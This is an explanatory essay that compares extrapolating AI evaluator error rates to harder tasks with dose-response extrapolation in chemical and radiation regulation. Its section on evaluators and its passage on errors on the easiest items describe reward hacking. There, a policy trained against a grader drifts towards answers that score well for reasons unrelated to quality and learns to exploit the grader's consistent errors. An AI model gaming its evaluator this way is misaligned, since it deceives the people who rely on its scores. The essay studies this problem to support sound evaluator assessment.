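# When to trust an AI evaluator on tasks harder than those it was tested on: lessons from dose-response extrapolation

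## What it means to use a fitted model beyond its data

Extrapolation means using a fitted model outside the range of the data it was fitted to. A straight line through four points and a neural network with billions of parameters both return a number for inputs far from their data, with no sign that it is less reliable than the rest. Regulators of chemicals and radiation have argued about such numbers for about seventy years, because many of the exposures they regulate are too small for any study to detect an effect. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related problem with evaluators, the automatic systems that score or accept another system's answers. They check an evaluator on tasks that people can grade and then rely on it for tasks that people cannot.

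### Dose and response

A dose-response curve relates the amount of an exposure to the frequency or size of its effect. In a cancer study of a chemical, the horizontal axis is usually the daily dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the vertical axis is the share of animals that develop tumours. Experimenters divide rodents into groups, give each group a different dose for most of the animals' lives, and count the tumours. One group gets no dose, and its tumour rate is the background rate. Only tumours in excess of that rate are attributed to the chemical. *Scientific Considerations for Evaluating Cancer Bioassays Conducted by the Ramazzini Institute* gives the usual design as 50 males and 50 females at each dose. The testing guidelines of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require an untreated group tested at the same time as the others.

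A test on 50 dosed animals can detect only a fairly large increase in tumours. Suppose that no untreated animal develops a tumour and four of the 50 dosed animals do. If the chemical were harmless, chance alone would put all four tumours in the dosed group about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With five tumours, the probability falls to about 3%, so the result is significant. The smallest increase that a group of this size can reveal is therefore roughly 10%, even when no untreated animals develop tumours. If five of the 50 untreated animals do, 13 dosed animals must develop tumours for the difference to be significant.

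Regulators care about much smaller risks than that. A document from the UK Food Standards Agency describes EPA's "virtually safe dose" as the dose that adds one cancer case per million people over a 70-year lifetime. That risk is a hundred thousand times smaller than the increase a 50-animal group can detect. Larger experiments don't solve this problem, because an experimenter would need about three million animals for a 95% chance of seeing even one tumour from a one-in-a-million risk, and couldn't distinguish that tumour from any that occur without exposure. Studies of people help somewhat, since they are often larger, but *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* lists the difficulty of measuring risk directly at very low exposures as a limitation of both human and animal studies.

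Regulators therefore fit a curve where they have data and extend it to where they have none. LibreTexts' *Dose-Response Assessment*, a textbook chapter, says a typical assessment needs to extrapolate from high experimental doses to low environmental ones, and from animals to people. Curve-fitting can extend estimates slightly beyond the data. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) says a conventional animal study can generally support modelling down to an added risk of between 1% and 10%, and larger studies of people can go below 1%. Further down, the guidelines warn, models that fit the data about equally well can diverge. Regulators then need some basis other than the data for choosing a curve. For many carcinogens, and for radiation, they have used a straight line down to zero dose, an assumption known as the linear no-threshold model.

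### How evaluators work

Evaluators come in several kinds, and they go wrong in different ways.

A reward model is an evaluator trained on human or other judgements. In the standard recipe, labellers see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developer collects a large number of such pairs. The reward model itself is usually a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with a small added component that outputs a single number in place of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how the Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to the labellers' choices. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

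P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so labellers should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 would give 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice. With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B.

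Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as scores of 2 and 1. A score of 2 therefore means only that labellers would probably prefer the answer to one with a lower score, not that the answer is correct or even good. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that labellers may favour a longer answer because it seems more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong. These biases are a minor problem on easy questions, but when labellers cannot work out the answer, they may have little besides length and confidence to judge by. The formula will still return a probability for any pair of texts, including two proofs that none of the labellers could have followed.

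Some reward models learn from correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model trains on answers labeled right or wrong and estimates the chance that a new answer is right. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, which requires a label for each step. Lambert notes that an outcome model's training labels depend only on the final answer, so they don't distinguish sound reasoning from faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

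A verifier marks an answer correct or incorrect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers by what they compare an answer with. Rule-based checkers extract the final answer, put it in a standard form, and compare it with an answer key. Execution-based checkers run a program through a set of tests, or pass a formal proof to software that checks each step. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge an answer against a reference. A language model that a developer simply prompts to grade, with or without a list of criteria (a rubric), is usually called a judge.

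A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. A rule-based checker tends to reject correct answers, because it can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different when they are the same number. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one study in the survey found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Program tests tend to accept wrong answers, since a program can pass every test written for it and still be wrong. After researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

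Developers use the scores in two main ways. They can generate many answers to the same prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N sampling. They can also use the score as the reward in training, so that the model producing the answers, called the policy, becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. In both cases, the evaluator grades answers and also helps determine which answers exist to be graded.

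### Work that people cannot readily grade

Developers use evaluators partly because they cost less than experts. A program can check an answer in a fraction of a second, while an expert may need an afternoon. For ordinary tasks, a developer could in principle pay for the expert's time, but increasingly the tasks are ones where expert grading is slow, disputed or unavailable. Gupta and Joshi describe how training with automatic checks has spread from mathematics and code to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where the checks rely on rubrics and judges. Errors in these checks can come from a wrong verdict or from a rubric with the wrong criteria.

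An extreme case in mathematics came in autumn 2026, when OpenAI submitted an AI-produced proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version is 1,147 pages long. There was also a version in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Five physicists and mathematicians took on the review.

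In their report of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." The formal statement that OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to establish that the object in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. The software could be trusted completely on the question it answered, but experts still had to make sure that it was the right question. Most evaluators guarantee neither that their answer is correct nor that they are answering the right question. For example, a judge that grades a medical explanation against a rubric can misread the explanation, and the rubric can omit what matters.

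### The two problems side by side

People can easily confuse two kinds of extrapolation when they use an evaluator. A reward model is a fitted function, and applying it to an unfamiliar kind of answer extrapolates that function. But anyone deciding whether to rely on an evaluator also needs to estimate how often it errs, using tests on answers whose correct verdicts are known. Extending that measured error rate to harder tasks is a second extrapolation, and it more closely resembles what a toxicologist does with a dose-response curve. It applies to reward models and to rule-based checkers that nobody trained.

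The data for the estimate cover a tested range, which is the range of task difficulty, answer-writer strength and training pressure over which someone has compared the evaluator's verdicts with known correct ones. Training pressure is how hard the policy has been optimised or selected against the evaluator's score. If a judge performed well on homework problems answered by a weak model, its tested range excludes research problems, and it also excludes homework problems answered by a strong model that has trained against that judge.

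| | Chemical or radiation risk | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst fits | Added risk as a function of dose | Error rate as a function of difficulty, answer-writer strength and training pressure |
| Where the data lie | Doses high enough for a measurable effect, plus a zero-dose group | Tasks with known correct verdicts |
| Where the analyst extends the fit | Down to everyday doses | Out to tasks that people cannot readily grade |
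| Who pays if the estimate is too optimistic | People exposed to the substance | Users and others who rely on wrong answers |
| Who pays if it is too pessimistic | Producers and their customers | Developers, and users who lose correct answers |

The last two rows need a qualification. In chemical regulation, a public agency generally chooses the extrapolation method, while a company pays for excessive caution. An AI developer often builds the evaluator, tests it, and decides where to apply it, and saves money if it concludes that human grading is unnecessary. Some of the harm from excessive optimism falls on the developer, since false acceptances during training can damage the next model, but the rest falls on people who had no part in the decision.

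Three further differences limit how much the comparison can carry.

Toxicologists extrapolate downwards from the lowest doses with a usable signal, and they also have a measurement at the far end of the gap, from the zero-dose group. EPA's default line runs between the two. EPA's standard fitting procedure also assumes that risk rises with dose. If that is right, the added risk anywhere in the gap lies between zero and the risk at its upper edge, whatever the shape of the curve. The background rate is itself uncertain, since zero tumours in 50 untreated animals is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, but measuring it still limits how wrong the extrapolation can be. Users of an evaluator have their good data on easy tasks, where the error rate corresponds to the background rate, and they extrapolate from there to harder tasks. The false acceptance rate could level off just past the tested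 range or climb towards 100%, and they have no measurement at the far end to rule out either.

Difficulty also has no physical unit, so "half as hard" has no fixed meaning in the way that "half of ten milligrams" does. One could measure difficulty by the hours an expert needs, the share of students who fail, or the share of attempts on which some reference model fails, but these scales may rank tasks differently. Even when they agree on the ranking, the shape of a trend can depend on the scale. For example, a relation that is straight when plotted against hours bends when plotted against the logarithm of hours. Extending a trend to harder tasks therefore requires choosing a scale first. Toxicology has a milder version of this problem. LibreTexts describes several ways to convert an animal dose to a human one, including using the ratio of body weights or that ratio raised to the power of three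 quarters. For a 30-gram mouse and a 70-kilogram person, the two results differ by a factor of about seven, but a toxicologist can state which conversion was used so that others can redo the calculation.

Finally, a policy in training changes in response to the evaluator's scores, whereas benzene has the same effect on bone marrow whatever curve an agency fits to the data. The policy can drift towards answers that score well for reasons unrelated to quality, a failure known as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where its scores are least reliable. An error rate measured before training may therefore describe answers that the policy no longer writes, even if the tasks have stayed the same.

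Even so, developers cannot easily avoid extrapolation. A developer who refuses to use an evaluator past its tested range must pay for human grading, where it exists, or leave the harder tasks alone, and both choices have drawbacks. Whoever approves the evaluator, or reviews that approval, has to decide whether the developer may use it on these harder tasks, how far beyond the tested range, and under what conditions. The answer can differ from one use to the next. An error rate that is tolerable when the evaluator sorts drafts for a human editor may be far too high when its verdicts are used to train the next model and nobody reads the drafts.

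## Measuring the tested range and fixing where extrapolation begins

Anyone who wants to use an evaluator beyond its tested range first has to establish that range. This requires a scale of task difficulty, a count of the evaluator's errors at several points along it, and a rule for where measurement stops and extrapolation starts. Toxicologists found good methods for counting and for choosing where extrapolation starts after decades of using worse ones. Those methods carry over fairly well to AI evaluators, but the scale is harder to establish.

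An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A developer has a grader that accepts or rejects mathematical proofs. Mathematicians sort problems into five levels, from routine exercises at level 1 to hard competition problems at level 5. One language model, which has never trained against the grader, writes proofs until the mathematicians have identified 1,000 wrong ones at each level. The grader then marks all 5,000, with these (invented) results:

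| Difficulty level | Wrong proofs | Accepted by the grader | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 22 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 28 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 62 | 6.2% |

The 2% at level 1 is the background rate. By level 5 the rate has tripled. The developer wants to use the grader on research problems, which the mathematicians put at level 8.

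### Choosing a scale

The developer measured the evaluator's errors against task difficulty, but could have measured them against the strength of the model writing the answers or the training pressure on that model.

Besides timing people or counting how many succeed, one can measure difficulty by asking them how hard a task looks. The makers of ReliabilityBench, one of the question sets that *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) draws on, collected people's assessments of difficulty along with their success rates, with 189 residents of the US and the UK taking part. One can also infer difficulty from the results of AI models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this for a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which assumes that

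P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Kelly and colleagues fitted the formula to 84,864 answers and used the results to decide which questions to publish.

People and models can disagree about which questions are hard. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions, and compared their accuracy with that of 18 models on the 136 questions that passed later checks. People did best on questions about images (84%) and worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%). The models got 98% of the mathematical questions right and 83% of the image questions. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.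 The researchers had kept only questions that made at least one model fail, which may exaggerate the disagreement, and the models were answering questions instead of grading answers. Still, a developer who sorts tasks by how hard people find them can't assume that an evaluator's errors will rise in the same order. An evaluator also only has to check answers, which can be easy even when the task is hard to solve, as with a sudoku.

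A more basic problem at the hard end is that solve times exist only for tasks somebody has solved, and success rates only for tasks with known answers. The research problems in the example are at level 8 because a mathematician guessed they belong there.

A developer can measure how strong the model writing the answers is by its success rate on tasks with known answers, or by a Bradley-Terry rating computed from head-to-head comparisons with other models. Strength matters partly because weak and strong models make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures in which a model slipped while carrying out a simple text procedure, and 111 of them came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one. A grader that reads the working should catch that easily. A strong model's mistakes may leave no such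 trace, so a grader that does well on a weak model's wrong answers may still miss them.

Training pressure is the easiest of the scales to put a number on. For best-of-N sampling the number can simply be N, and for training it can be the count of training steps. To compare the two, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for different outputs have moved from where they started. Best-of-N sampling produces a divergence of at most

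ln N − (N − 1)/N

so keeping the best of four answers gives up to 0.64, and keeping the best of 16 gives up to 1.84. With N = 1 there is no selection and the divergence is zero. Training pressure therefore resembles a dose fairly closely, since it has a true zero and the experimenter sets it. Equal divergence need not mean equal damage to the evaluator's accuracy, however.

With all three scales included, the tested range is a three-dimensional region instead of an interval on one scale. The proof grader's developer varied only difficulty, so the results hold only for that one writer and for zero training pressure. Testing three writers at four amounts of training pressure on all five levels would take 60 combinations, or 60,000 wrong proofs at 1,000 each. A developer who can't test them all could at least test the worst case, which combines the hardest level, the strongest writer and the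 most training pressure.

### Why difficulty levels are only an ordering

Level 4 is harder than level 3, and level 3 is harder than level 2, but nothing makes the two gaps equal. The mathematicians could have labelled their five levels 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 without contradicting any judgement they made. The labels affect the shape of the curve, though. On the original labels, the false acceptance rate roughly follows

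rate = 2 + 0.2625(x − 1)² percent

where x is the level. This curve passes through the measured rates at levels 1 and 5 and runs at most 0.4 points above them in between. It bends upwards. On the new labels, z = (x − 1)², the same formula becomes

rate = 2 + 0.2625z percent

which is a straight line. The grader has accepted exactly the same proofs in both cases. So "assume that the error rate keeps rising in a straight line" is not a definite instruction until someone has fixed the labels.

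Item response theory doesn't solve this problem. Its difficulty numbers look evenly spaced only because the analyst assumed the S-shaped formula above. An analyst who stretched the difficulty and ability scales and changed the formula to match would fit the data equally well.

Doses in milligrams per kilogram are different, because the usual conversions multiply every dose in a study by the same number. In a mouse study from EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), daily doses of 50 and 100 milligrams per kilogram correspond to human doses of 2.83 and 5.67. The second is still twice the first, so a straight dose-response line stays straight after the conversion.

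Toxicologists face a version of the problem. EPA's 2005 guidelines tell assessors to begin by choosing a dose metric, which might be the amount swallowed, the amount that reaches an organ, or the total that builds up in the body. These aren't always proportional to one another. If an enzyme turns a chemical into its harmful form, and high doses exceed the enzyme's capacity, doubling the amount swallowed won't double the amount of the harmful form. The same response can therefore plot as a straight line or a curve, depending on the metric. Toxicologists can measure the chemical in blood and tissue and use those measurements to argue which metric is right, but no comparable measurement exists for the difficulty of a proof.

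A developer can't remove the arbitrariness of the scale, but can limit the harm it does. The developer should commit to a scale before looking at any error rates, since it is otherwise easy to pick labels that make the trend look mild. Publishing sample tasks for each level also helps, because a reviewer can then check whether a new task belongs at the level the developer gave it.

### What an absence of errors proves

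Suppose a second grader sees 500 wrong proofs and rejects every one. Its false acceptance rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the verdicts are independent, the chance of n correct rejections in a row is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For n = 500, the bound is 0.6%. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples above 30, to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. With ten trials, the rule gives 30% and the exact calculation gives 26%.

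The bound falls slowly as the test grows. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs 3,000 correct rejections and no errors. One error among 500 proofs raises the bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

The rule gives too low a bound if every answer in the test set is counted as an independent trial. Only wrong answers can test for false acceptance, so if 450 of 500 answers are correct, the grader had 50 chances to accept a wrong one, and the bound is 6%. Near-copies also count for less than independent trials, because an evaluator that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* come in families of four variants, and Kelly and colleagues put the correlation of failures within a family at between 0.09 and 0.20 for the 12 best models. At 0.20, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 3 × 0.20, or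 1.6. A set of 500 such questions then counts as about 310 independent ones, and the bound rises to nearly 1%.

Some statisticians object that bounds of this kind mislead in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several of them. Suppose two graders check separate halves of each proof, and each has caught all of 300 errors. Each grader's miss rate has an upper bound of 1%, which suggests a combined bound of 2%. But if the two rates added up to 2%, the chance of catching all 600 errors would be about 0.25%, far below the 5% that defines a 95% bound. The correct 95% bound on the sum is 1%, the same as for either grader alone.

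*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* proposes a Bayesian alternative. The analyst starts from a probability distribution, called a prior, that reflects what is known about similar cases, updates it with the data, and carries the whole distribution into later calculations. The paper argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative." For an evaluator, the prior might come from the error rates of earlier versions. This approach makes sense for a developer comparing the expected losses from two graders. It works less well when the developer is seeking approval, because the developer chooses the prior and gains if it is optimistic. A prior is also much harder for a reviewer to check than a count of 500.

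### From the no-effect level to the benchmark dose

For harms other than cancer, toxicologists long set safe limits by dividing the no observed adverse effect level by a safety factor. This level is the highest tested dose at which the animals showed no statistically significant harm. But the animals may show no significant harm either because the chemical is harmless at that dose or because the study used too few of them to detect the harm.

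If no untreated animals develop tumours, five animals with tumours in a dosed group of 50 are enough for a significant result, but a group of 10 needs four. A dose that gives tumours to three animals out of 10 therefore counts as a no-effect level in the small study, while the same rate in the larger study would give 15 animals tumours, which is an obvious effect. *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes* (Crump, 1984) observed that smaller experiments tend to produce larger no-effect levels, and that there seemed to be no general rules for defining one. A company that tested fewer animals could therefore expect regulators to permit a higher dose.

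EPA also criticizes the method for limiting the no-effect level to the doses the experimenter chose to test, and for ignoring how steeply harm increases above that level. It adds that the level doesn't correspond to a fixed risk, so two chemicals at their no-effect levels may be harming quite different shares of the animals.

Sand, Portier and Krewski (2011), in *A Signal-to-Noise Crossover Dose as the Point of Departure*, estimated how large those shares are. They fitted curves to 786 data sets from the US National Toxicology Program's rodent cancer studies, all of which showed tumours increasing with dose. At the supposed no-effect dose, the median estimate was that 6% of the animals that would otherwise have stayed free of the tumour developed it, and the median upper bound was 11%. In one data set out of 20, the estimate was 33% or more. Sand and colleagues left out chemicals that showed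 no trend, so the figures don't describe harmless substances, but a false no-effect level does damage only when the substance is harmful.

A developer who reports "no significant increase in errors up to level 5" could be making the same mistake. In the proof grader's data, the first significant increase over background comes at level 4, where the grader accepted 40 wrong proofs compared with 20 at level 1, so the no-effect level is level 3. If the developer had tested only 100 wrong proofs at each level and found about the same rates, the grader would have accepted 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 of them at levels 1 to 5. Six is not significantly more than two, so the smaller sample would raise the no-effect level from 3 to 5, even though the error rate at level 5 is three times the background.

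Crump proposed the benchmark dose as a replacement. The analyst chooses a small increase in the effect, often 10%, fits a curve to the results from all the dose groups, and finds the dose at which the curve reaches that increase. The starting point is the lower confidence limit on that dose. Other things being equal, a smaller study gives a wider confidence interval and so a lower limit, which means that a company that tests fewer animals now gets a stricter standard. EPA credits Crump with the name but finds a similar idea in a procedure that Mantel and Bryan published in 1961.

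The method works only when the data show some harm. EPA recommends fitting a curve only when the effect shows a significant trend with dose. A grader that makes no mistakes at any tested level gives the developer an upper bound of 3/n on the error rate at each level, but no information about how errors grow. So a developer whose grader starts to fail at level 4 knows more about how it will perform at level 6 than one whose grader makes no mistakes up to level 5.

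So testing should concentrate where errors begin to appear. EPA describes simulations of animal studies in which the most precise estimates came from designs with two dose groups showing an effect, one of them near the benchmark. In those designs, doubling each group from 10 litters to 20 barely improved the estimates. By analogy, a developer whose evaluator gets a perfect score on easy items should probably write harder items before adding more easy ones.

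### EPA's two-stage method

EPA's 2005 guidelines split the assessment of a carcinogen into two stages. The assessor first fits a curve within the range of the observations and picks a starting point near the lower end of that range, then extrapolates from that point in the second stage. The stages are separate because curves that agree within the observed range can diverge below it (discussed in a later section).

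The starting point is generally the lower 95% confidence limit on the lowest dose that the data can support. According to EPA, setting it above some of the data means ignoring what those data show about the curve at low doses, while setting it far below all of the data makes it depend mostly on the model.

In the second stage, unless evidence about how the chemical causes cancer supports another shape, the assessor draws a straight line from the starting point to zero added risk at zero dose. If L is the lower limit on the dose that adds a 10% risk, the line is

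risk = 0.1 × dose / L

EPA gives a worked case for dibromochloromethane, a by-product of chlorinating drinking water. Liver tumours appeared in 6 of 50 untreated mice, 10 of 49 mice at the lower dose and 19 of 50 at the higher. The equivalent human doses were 0, 2.83 and 5.67 milligrams per kilogram per day. EPA fitted the curve

P(d) = b + (1 − b)(1 − e^(−qd))

where P(d) is the share of mice with tumours at dose d, b is the background rate, and q sets how fast the risk grows. The best fit had b = 0.111 and q = 0.056. The quantity 1 − e^(−qd) is the extra risk, meaning the share of otherwise tumour-free animals that develop a tumour because of the dose. It reaches 10% at 1.88 milligrams per kilogram, and the lower confidence limit on that dose is 1.20. The line is then

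risk = 0.1 × dose / 1.20 ≈ 0.083 × dose

A person who takes in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram every day has an estimated added lifetime risk of about 8 in 100,000. EPA treats such figures as upper bounds. An added risk of one in a million corresponds to a daily dose of 0.000012 milligrams per kilogram, a hundred thousand times lower than the starting point. Nearly all of the range between those two doses has no data, so the risk there is estimated from the straight line.

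EPA also fitted a more flexible curve to the same mouse data, with an extra term in the square of the dose. It passed exactly through all three measured rates. Its best estimate of the 10% dose was 2.91, about 50% higher than the first curve's. But its lower limit was 1.25, almost the same as the first curve's, so the choice of curve hardly affected the starting point. In another of EPA's examples, though, curves that all fit acceptably give lower limits between 1.7 and 6.9. EPA prefers the lowest when the spread is that wide.

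### The proof grader's starting point

The first stage carries over to the proof grader without much change. The developer has to choose a benchmark increase, and 2 percentage points is a reasonable choice, since it doubles the background rate and 1,000 proofs per level are enough to detect it. The starting point is the level at which the fitted curve has risen by that much:

0.2625(x − 1)² = 2

x = 1 + √(2 / 0.2625) ≈ 3.8

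The total false acceptance rate at level 3.8 is 4%, of which half is background.

This 3.8 is a best estimate. EPA would normally use the lower confidence limit, which is roughly 3.4 for these data. If the developer had tested only 100 proofs per level, the lower limit would drop to about 3.0. The smaller test therefore lowers the developer's limit under the benchmark approach, whereas it raised the limit from level 3 to level 5 under the no-effect approach. The example uses 3.8 because anyone can recompute it from the curve, but a real assessment should use the lower limit.

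The starting point also depends on the chosen benchmark increase. An increase of 1 point would put it at about level 3.0, and 4 points would put it at 4.9. EPA has no fixed rule for choosing the benchmark and asks assessors to justify each choice. It also asks them always to report the dose for a 10% extra risk, so that others can compare chemicals on the same terms. Developers have no such common figure yet, so a reviewer should ask whether the developer chose the benchmark before or after seeing the results.

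The starting point is at level 3.8, but the developer has good data up to level 5. The data extend past the starting point because the developer extrapolates in the opposite direction from a toxicologist. A toxicologist goes from the starting point towards lower doses, away from the data, while the proof grader's developer goes towards harder problems and passes through the data at levels 4 and 5 on the way. Between 3.8 and 5, the developer should use the measured rates. The starting point marks where the grader has measurably begun to get worse, and the developer can't shift it by adding a level 6 with a handful of proofs. The stretch with no data begins at level 5, and the research problems are three levels further on.

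The second stage does not carry over, because the developer has no known value at level 8 or beyond to aim a line at.

EPA asks assessors to accompany the starting point with a short narrative explaining which effect the number describes, which population the study used, and how steep the curve is at that point. For the proof grader, the narrative would state that the figure is for false acceptances, that one model, not trained against the grader, wrote all the proofs, and that mathematicians assigned the levels by judgement. It would also state that at level 3.8 the error rate is rising by about 1.4 points per level and accelerating.

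### Errors on the easiest items

EPA subtracts the background rate, but people who rely on an evaluator can't, since a wrong proof that the grader accepts at level 1 does as much harm as one it accepts because the problem is hard. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* give developers a reason to check, rather than assume, that a good modern evaluator has a background rate of practically zero.

On questions that people typically answer in about a minute, the five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested were wrong between 2.2% and 4.4% of the time on a single try. A small share of these errors may be grading mistakes. The grader was a language model that compared each answer with a reference. A second model audited the rejected answers and flagged 3% of them, or about 0.3% of all answers, as possibly correct. The audit covered only rejected answers, so it doesn't estimate how many wrong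 answers the grader accepted.

These percentages are not background rates for any evaluator, because the models were answering questions rather than grading answers. The researchers also chose questions that models tend to get wrong, so the error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, and even the best of them made mistakes. The background rate therefore needs measuring as carefully, and on as many items, as the rates at harder levels.

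Small background rates also add up. A grader that accepts 2% of wrong proofs has an 87% chance of accepting at least one in a batch of 100, if its errors are independent. Kelly and colleagues saw a similar effect when they required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The best model got 97.8% of single answers right but met this requirement for only 92.4% of families. Averaged over all the models, about half of the failures came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and about half from questions that it sometimes got right. If graders err in a similar pattern, running a grader several times and taking the majority verdict can remove some of the occasional errors. The consistent errors will remain, and a policy in training can learn to exploit them because the same wrong answer earns the reward every time.

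## How radiation regulators chose between a threshold and a straight line

Once a regulator has a starting point, it has to choose the shape of the curve below it. Radiation regulators have argued about that choice since the 1950s, and they have better data on people than chemical regulators usually do. Most use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which draws a straight line down to zero dose. Critics think the risk disappears, or turns into a benefit, somewhere below the doses at which studies can measure it.

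The gray (Gy) is the unit for the energy that radiation deposits in tissue. Regulators adjust that figure for the type of radiation and the organs exposed, and state the result in sieverts (Sv) or, in the United States, in rem (1 Sv is 100 rem). For gamma rays reaching the whole body, one gray is about one sievert. The average American receives about 3 millisieverts (mSv) a year from natural sources. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power and most other civilian uses of radioactive material, lets a licensed operation expose a member of the public to up to 1 mSv a year on top of that, and a worker to up to 50 mSv.

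### Four candidate shapes

The table gives an invented example of each proposed curve. D is the dose in grays, and the results are percentage points added to a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer. All four give 5 points at 1 Gy, close to the round figure that radiation bodies commonly use.

| Shape | Added risk (points) | At 1,000 mGy | At 100 mGy | At 10 mGy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5D | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
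| Linear-quadratic | 2.5D + 2.5D² | 5 | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| Threshold at 100 mGy | 0 up to 0.1 Gy, then 5.56(D − 0.1) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hormesis | 6D² − D | 5 | −0.04 | −0.009 |

The linear-quadratic curve comes from a theory of how radiation breaks chromosomes. In this theory, damage from a single particle track gives the term in D, and damage that requires two tracks to hit the same place at about the same time gives the term in D². At low doses double hits are rare, so the squared term becomes negligible and the curve approaches a straight line, which in this example is half as steep as the linear curve. Radiation scientists often approximate this shallower slope by dividing the slope from high-dose data by a number called the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor. The linear-quadratic curve therefore has no threshold either, and at low doses it differs from the linear one only in slope.

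The other two curves differ from LNT on whether low doses are harmful. With a threshold, doses below some level do no harm, so a regulator could ignore them however many people received them. With hormesis, low doses protect against cancer, so reducing them would make people worse off.

### From fruit flies to cancer

The straight line entered radiation protection through genetics. Hermann Muller showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and over the next two decades experiments showed that the number of mutations rose roughly in proportion to the dose. In his Nobel lecture of December 1946, Muller said these results ruled out a threshold. Ten years later a panel of geneticists at the US National Academy of Sciences took the same view of inherited damage. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis made a similar case for cancer. He compared leukaemia rates in four exposed groups,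 including atomic-bomb survivors and patients treated with X-rays for a spinal disease, and argued that risk rose in proportion to dose. The linear no-threshold model has underlain much of US radiation regulation since the late 1950s, as the NRC recounted in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021).

Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts and a leading advocate of hormesis, has argued in many papers that this history is a scandal. Some weeks before his Nobel lecture, Muller received a manuscript by Ernst Caspari, who had exposed flies to a low, steady dose of gamma rays for three weeks and found no significant increase in mutations. Muller didn't mention this result in the lecture. Calabrese also accuses the 1956 panel of leaving out some of its members' estimates of genetic damage to hide how widely they disagreed. In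 his account, later committees took over a conclusion that was based on deception.

Jan Beyea, a physicist, replied in 2016 in the journal that had published one of these papers. He denied that the 1956 report was corrupt. He also argued that later committees formed their own views from data on mice and people, with little use of the fly data, rather than simply deferring to the report. He thought the United States would probably have adopted LNT in the 1950s even without the 1956 panel.

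Calabrese is right that Muller spoke with more certainty in his 1946 lecture than the low-dose data allowed, and that he knew of at least one result that suggested a threshold. But that result came from a single experiment that nobody had yet repeated, and leaving it out of a lecture is far from fraud. Muller's conduct also matters less than Calabrese suggests, because the case for a straight line for cancer now depends on studies of exposed people, most of which had barely begun in 1946.

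### What a 20% baseline hides

The most important of these is the Life Span Study, which has followed about 120,000 people since 1950. Most of them were in Hiroshima or Nagasaki when the bombs fell, and the rest were residents who were away. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from their location and shielding, then matched names to death certificates and cancer registries.

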